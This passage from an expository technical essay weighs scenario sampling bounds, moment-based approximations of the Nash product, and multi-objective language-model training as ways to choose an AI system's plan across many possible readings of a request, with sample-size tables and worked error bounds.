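It drops out because the problem is convex. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) explains that in convex problems, the number of constraints whose removal would improve the solution is never larger than the number of decision variables. With d = 100, at most 100 of the sampled readings limit the plan. The others are in effect tests that the plan has passed, which gives evidence about how it would do on unsampled readings.

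The number of samples required depends a good deal on what counts as a decision variable. The robot with 100 states has 400 visit frequencies. But if every reading is a list of weights on ten features, such as files moved and gigabytes freed, the constraints depend only on the ten feature totals and on t, so d is 11. The table shows how many samples the formula requires when b is one in a million.

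| Tolerated share of readings, e | 10 features (d = 11) | 99 features (d = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 993 | 4,553 |
| 1% | 4,964 | 22,764 |
| 0.1% | 49,632 | 227,632 |

Reducing b to one in ten billion raises the number of samples from 4,553 to just 4,922, because b appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing e requires many more samples, and for the strictest case with 99 features, using all 59,049 readings would take less computation than sampling. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) derives a sharper formula that lowers the 4,553 samples to 3,303.

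Engineers use this method to design controllers for machines whose exact properties they don't know. For example, Campi and colleagues choose two settings for a noise-cancelling device. Using 5,206 random versions of the system, they guarantee that the remaining variance is at most 1.16 in all but 1% of the possible systems, with a one in ten billion chance of error. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same bound.

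The formula gives no guarantee for non-convex problems, such as those that forbid lotteries. For these, the designer can solve the problem first and then count how many sampled readings determined the solution. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* gives a formula for bounding the risk from this count. If 10 of 1,000 sampled readings determined the solution, the plan fails under readings with a total credence of at most about 7% (again with b at one in a million).

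Sampling no longer ensures that the strict worst case is considered. If all 59,049 readings are equally probable and one of them is the worst for some plan, a sample of 4,553 will miss it about 93% of the time. The sampling guarantee also limits only how often the plan does worse than t, not by how much. Taylor's guarantee relative to shutting down no longer holds, because the intended reading may not be in the sample and the plan may do serious harm under it. The Nash product's ban on losses weakens in the same way, because only sampled readings can rule out an option.

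Sampling also makes maximin depend on credences, which it otherwise doesn't use. If the credences are wrong, the 5% is wrong too. Campi and colleagues note that the probabilities can instead express how much each situation matters, so a designer could draw severe readings more often. The designer could also search for bad readings, as McMahan and colleagues' adversary does, and add them to the random sample.

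Extreme readings also cause trouble for averages. Suppose a reading has a credence of one in 100,000 and an option would lose a million under it. The reading should lower the option's expected value by 10. A sample of 4,553 readings will miss it about 96% of the time, which makes the estimate 10 too high. If the reading turns up once, it lowers the estimate by about 220 instead of 10.

### Moments in place of a list

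Another approach replaces the list of readings with a few statistics. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study how to choose among an AI system's possible responses when a large population disagrees about them. They describe each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features, so a response's value to a person is a weighted sum. Readings can take the place of people if each reading is also a list of weights.

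The first moment is the average of the weights, and it is all the expected value rule needs. The second moment contains the averages of products of two weights, the third of products of three, and so on. The Nash product depends on the average logarithm of the gain, which no finite number of moments determines exactly. But Ge and colleagues replace the logarithm with a polynomial of degree k that stays close to it. The average of that polynomial depends only on the first k moments. If r is the ratio of the highest possible gain to the lowest, the error in the average logarithm is at most

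(√r − 1)/(k + 1) × ((√r − 1)/(√r + 1))^k.

If all gains lie between 1 and 9, then r = 9, and four moments give an error of at most 0.025, or about 2.5% of the Nash product. When r is 100, it takes about twenty moments to bring the error bound below 0.01. When r is 10,000, twenty moments give a bound above 3, which is too large to be useful. The approximation therefore works best when no reading comes close to losing out, but the Nash product differs most from the average when one does.

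The amount of computation now depends on the number of features. The fourth moment has 715 distinct entries with 10 features and more than four million with 99. The twentieth moment has about ten million even with 10 features.

Ge and colleagues also ask what data a designer would need, which matters if the credences come from what many users meant by similar requests. If each person makes only one comparison between two responses, a designer with enough people and a wide enough range of comparisons can estimate the average weights, but not how much the weights vary. For example, if half the population wants one thing and half wants the exact opposite, every comparison splits evenly, whatever they disagree about. Two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the whole distribution of weights. Developers usually collect preference data as anonymous single comparisons, which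 can support the expected value rule but not the Nash product or a penalty for variance.

### Training a large model

The guarantees for visit frequencies don't carry over to training a language model, because that problem isn't convex. A developer adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, and training may never find the plan that a rule ranks highest. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining objectives, including a weighted average and a method based on Nash bargaining. The models had to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. The objectives all applied at once, so they weren't rival readings, but the computational problem is similar.

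Even with only three objectives, training often improved the easier two at the expense of accuracy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, this happened under eight of the nine methods, and the model failed to learn under the ninth. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same procedure, it happened only under the weighted average. Lu and Jiang trace the problem to how each objective's score varies with the combined score. If responses with a high combined score tend to be less accurate, a small training step towards higher combined scores lowers accuracy. Their method raises an objective's weight when this relationship becomes too weak. In one test, it reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 under the weighted average.

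Some of the methods combine the objectives' gradients, the directions in which each one would change the model's parameters. This takes a separate backward pass through the model for every objective, as Lu and Jiang note about one such method, so 59,049 readings would require 59,049 backward passes at every training step. Combining the scores first takes only one backward pass, but the developer still has to score every response under each reading or a sample of the readings.
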